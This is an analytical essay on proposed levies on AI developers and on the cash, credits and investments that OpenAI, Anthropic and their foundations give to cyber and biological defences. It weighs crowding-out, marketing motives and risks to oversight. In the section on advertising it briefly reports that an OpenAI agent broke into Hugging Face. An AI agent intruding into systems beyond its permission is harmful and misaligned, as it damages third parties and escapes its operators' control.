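The effect on safety research also depends on what the government taxes. A levy on computing power would tax an alignment experiment at the same rate as a training run for a new product. Exempting safety research would fix this, but developers could relabel other research to qualify, as they could under a spending quota. A levy on sales would avoid both problems because most alignment research isn't sold.

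A government might also offer a discount to developers that reduced their risk, which would bring the levy closer to Pigou's tax. But inspectors can check weight security more easily than alignment, so developers would probably earn most of their discounts through security. A developer might then move engineers from alignment to security to lower its bill, even if the levy itself had not displaced any alignment work.

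## What AI companies and their foundations already pay towards public defences

AI developers pay no such levy today, but several give cash, free model access or start-up investment to people who defend the public against cyberattacks and disease. On the property view, money for guarding a company's weights would never have gone to such causes. The existing support shows that developers can pay for public protection, but they rarely disclose which budget it came from, so it is unclear whether their security money could have been used this way.

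### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its term for helping society withstand the risks of AI. As of that December, it had not said how quickly it would give the money away, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* (2025).

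Bret Taylor, the foundation's chair, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* in March 2026 that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. That sum also covers life sciences, jobs and community programmes, and part of it counts towards the $25 billion pledge.

Much less has gone to resilience so far. In mid-2026, Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of resilience grants. They cover biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Only the first two are clearly societal defences, and he did not say how much each area would get. In September the foundation announced over $125 million for health datasets alone, according to *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026).

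The foundation's $17.2 million grant to SecureBio is a clear example of funding for a public defence. SecureBio looks for new pathogens by sequencing genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. *Building a three day early warning* says the money will cut the time from sample to result from fourteen days to three, and extend the swab programme to three more cities. The grant will also pay for more sequencing at SecureBio's laboratory, which had been running well below capacity because supplies were too expensive.

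These grants come from the foundation's assets, so OpenAI's security spending can affect them only indirectly. Suppose OpenAI spent an extra $100 million on security that brought no commercial return, and its market value fell by the same amount. The foundation's stake would lose $26 million. If the foundation gave away about 0.8% of its stake each year ($1 billion of $130 billion), it would give roughly $200,000 less that year. Even if the whole reduction came out of resilience grants, the crowding-out rate would be 0.2%.

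Zaremba explains the programme by saying that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, but that he now considers alignment only one part of the problem. On cyber defence, he expects to concentrate on organisations that can't afford to protect themselves, since large companies can. Independent foundations make the same argument for funding neglected work.

### Project Glasswing

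Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to help selected organisations find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. The project gave them access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic did not plan to release generally. The launch partners included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations.

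Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) promises up to $100 million in model usage credits and reports $4 million in cash for open-source software. Of the cash, $2.5 million went to two security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* gives the same amounts. By August, Anthropic was describing the $4 million as already donated but gave no figure for the credits participants had used.

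Some of this cash may have been announced twice. In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) reported $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business AWS and two of their subsidiaries. AWS said it gave $2.5 million. If the five corporate groups paid equally, Anthropic also gave $2.5 million, which may be the same $2.5 million announced as part of Project Glasswing.

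In January, Anthropic had also committed $1.5 million to the Python Software Foundation, which said the money would arrive over two years (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation*). The gift is mainly for the security of Python, a programming language, but also supports the foundation's ordinary work.

In August, Anthropic added $35 million of credits for open-source security. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), which the company filed under "Product", also announced that business customers could now pay to scan their own code with its strongest model. The credits could plausibly have come from a sales or marketing budget, then, although Anthropic doesn't identify the source.

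Project Glasswing may also protect model weights. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found a way for an ordinary user to take complete control of a machine running Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers and presumably on many AI developers' servers too. Fixing the flaw helps both hospitals and AI companies, so the cost is partly spending on weight security and partly spending on societal defence.

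### OpenAI's credits and investments

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion in subsidised access to the company's cyber defence models, training and technical support. The offer is for organisations with small security budgets, such as water utilities, community banks and local governments, and OpenAI wants them to use it within six months. The company argues that defenders have a short time to repair their systems before AI-enabled attacks become far more common.

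Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the $1 billion as "credit against OpenAI's own products", so it is not a cash donation. OpenAI gives no cash amount and doesn't say which budget will bear the cost. If OpenAI provides the training and support by borrowing engineers who protect its own systems, the public defence could directly displace weight security. The usual worry is that weight security will displace public defence.

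OpenAI has also bought shares in biodefence companies. In November 2025 it led a $15 million investment round in Red Queen Bio, a start-up working on defences against AI-enabled biological weapons. A month earlier it had backed the biosecurity software company Valthos. The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025) quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, as saying the company wanted to increase "the overall resilience of the overall ecosystem". OpenAI's contribution to the $15 million does not appear to be public.

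An investment can pay for the same laboratory work as a grant, but the investor may get its money back with a profit. OpenAI most likely used capital that it would otherwise have invested in other start-ups, so the investment probably displaced little alignment work or weight security.

### Money for outside safety research

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, has an AI Safety Fund that pays for research outside their companies. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a project at the California Institute of Technology on detecting protein-based biological threats. Most of the other projects test AI models or develop ways to supervise them, so the fund only partly pays for societal defences. The announcement does not identify the company budgets behind the grants.

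OpenAI's nonprofit gave $1 million in 2024 to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, which has since disbanded, Observer reports. This was apparently the same fund under an earlier administrator. The nonprofit gave away about $7.6 million in total that year, far less than it now plans to give.

OpenAI itself has given more to alignment. In February 2026 it promised $7.5 million to the British government's Alignment Project, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Later grants to 14 organisations, including one for a project on sharing information about AI-enabled biological threats, totalled only $1 million. Each recipient could also get up to $1 million in credits, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*.

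### Cash, credits and revenue

The table leaves out gifts purely for alignment research and the joint grant to the Linux Foundation, which may overlap with Project Glasswing.

| Giver and purpose | Date | Form | Amount | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | Mid-2026 | Cash | Over $130 million | Being finalised when announced |
| Anthropic, open-source groups in Glasswing | April 2026 | Cash | $4 million | Paid by August |
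| Anthropic, Python Software Foundation | January 2026 | Cash | $1.5 million | Over two years |
| OpenAI, 14 organisations | 2026 | Cash | $1 million | Promised |
| OpenAI, Daybreak | September 2026 | Credits, training and support | $1 billion | Over six months |
| Anthropic, Glasswing | April 2026 | Credits | Up to $100 million | Amount used not stated |
| Anthropic, open-source security | August 2026 | Credits | $35 million | Starting with a few pilot grants |
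| OpenAI and others, Red Queen Bio | November 2025 | Shares | $15 million | OpenAI's part not stated |

Anthropic's cash gifts in the first nine months of 2026 come to $5.5 million, or $8 million if its share of the March grant was separate. Its revenue over the same period was about $33.1 billion, so it gave between 0.017% and 0.024% of that, or one to one and a half hours of revenue. These figures slightly overstate what it paid in that period, because the Python money arrives over two years.

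OpenAI has not published accounts for the period. Its identifiable cash gifts to societal defences in 2026 total at most about $3.5 million, assuming it paid a fifth of the March grant. The foundation's $130 million is much larger, but it comes from a shareholder's assets, so it would be misleading to express it as a share of the company's revenue.

At list price, Anthropic's $135 million of credits would be about 0.4% of its revenue, but they could cost the company less. If running the models costs 30% of the list price and participants used all the credits on otherwise idle computers, Anthropic would spend about $40 million. If its computers were already full, or the participants would have paid for the same work, it would lose close to $135 million in sales. Unused credits would cost it nothing.

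Some of Glasswing's launch partners, including Apple and JPMorganChase, could easily have paid full price. Credits for these companies may only discount work they would have done anyway, even if their repairs protect millions of other people. OpenAI's offer to small utilities is more likely to fund work that would not have happened otherwise.

These announcements show that a company's money can reach societal defences, so the strict version of the property view, in which it never could, is wrong. But none of them describes money moved out of a weight security budget, and the more likely sources are marketing, investment capital and a foundation's shares. If Anthropic had spent $100 million less on weight security in 2026 and divided the savings in proportion to its revenue, as little as $17,000 would have gone to cash gifts of this kind.

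### How much the gifts can achieve

The usual complaint is that the gifts are tiny compared with the danger. Anthropic suggests in its own announcement that cybercrime may cost the world about $500 billion a year. The OpenAI Foundation's entire $130 million is less than Coefficient Giving had given to biosecurity alone in 2026. SecureBio says that a system large enough to robustly protect a country would need "significantly more money and effort" than its grant provides.

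A small gift can still be worth making if it pays for a repair that everyone can use, or shows a government what a larger programme would cost. SecureBio justifies its own project by the second reason, so the grant is better seen as a first step towards public funding than as a substitute for it.

Another weakness of credits is that they pay for only one of the things defenders need. Infrastructure operators have long been short of "budget, manpower and time", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). A model can give a water utility a list of flaws, but somebody still has to test the repairs and install them without interrupting the water supply. OpenAI acknowledges this and is running a pilot that combines access with training. The company has not said how many defenders are in the first group, according to Help Net Security.

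The help can also end. Once Anthropic's credits run out, Glasswing participants pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens to use Mythos Preview. A team that used a billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens would owe $50,000. A bank like JPMorganChase can easily afford that, but a volunteer project might not be able to. OpenAI's offer is due to run out in about six months, but utilities will need to keep finding flaws for as long as they run software.

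### Advertising and the market for security products

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that OpenAI made its $1 billion promise on the day it began releasing Astra, which it rates as a critical cyber risk. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) adds that OpenAI was under scrutiny after its agent broke into Hugging Face, and that both it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. These circumstances give both companies a commercial reason to announce large numbers, though they don't show that the help is useless.

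Anthropic has faced a similar charge. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the widely used program curl, called its Mythos model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt", according to Patch Day Alert's *Daybreak shipped without a single number of its own*. He was criticising the model, not the donations, and Anthropic can point to repaired flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

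Both companies also sell what they are giving away. On the same day as the subsidy, OpenAI announced more than 35 partner products and services that use its cyber models. A utility that trains its staff on Daybreak may find it easier to keep paying than to switch to a competitor. The subsidy could earn OpenAI more than it costs, which would make it an ordinary sales expense. It would still protect the public, and a company is more likely to continue such help if it profits from it.

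### Gifts that affect oversight

SecureBio also tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological dangers. It might hesitate to publish a harsh result if it hoped for another grant from the OpenAI Foundation. SecureBio says the $17.2 million grant can pay only for pathogen detection and doesn't limit what it may publish, and that its AI team has separate leadership and budgets. These safeguards are better at preventing direct interference than at keeping SecureBio from gradually becoming less willing to publish harsh results.

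Better public defences might also make developers less careful. A company could reason that earlier detection of outbreaks makes weaker safeguards acceptable, much as Google DeepMind reasoned about weight security. This would be a mistake at the scale of SecureBio's grant, because earlier detection doesn't stop the attack and helps with only some kinds of biological harm.

Voluntary gifts could also help companies resist a compulsory charge by letting them say they already pay. There is little sign of this so far, though the DNA screening law that AI companies' leaders want would bind DNA sellers rather than AI companies.

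The danger would be greater if a law let developers subtract their gifts from a levy. A developer that owed $200 million could instead give credits with a list price of $200 million. If running the models cost 30% of that price and the computers would otherwise have been idle, the developer would spend only $60 million, and wastewater laboratories and vaccine factories would receive no cash. Legislators could prevent this by accepting only cash.
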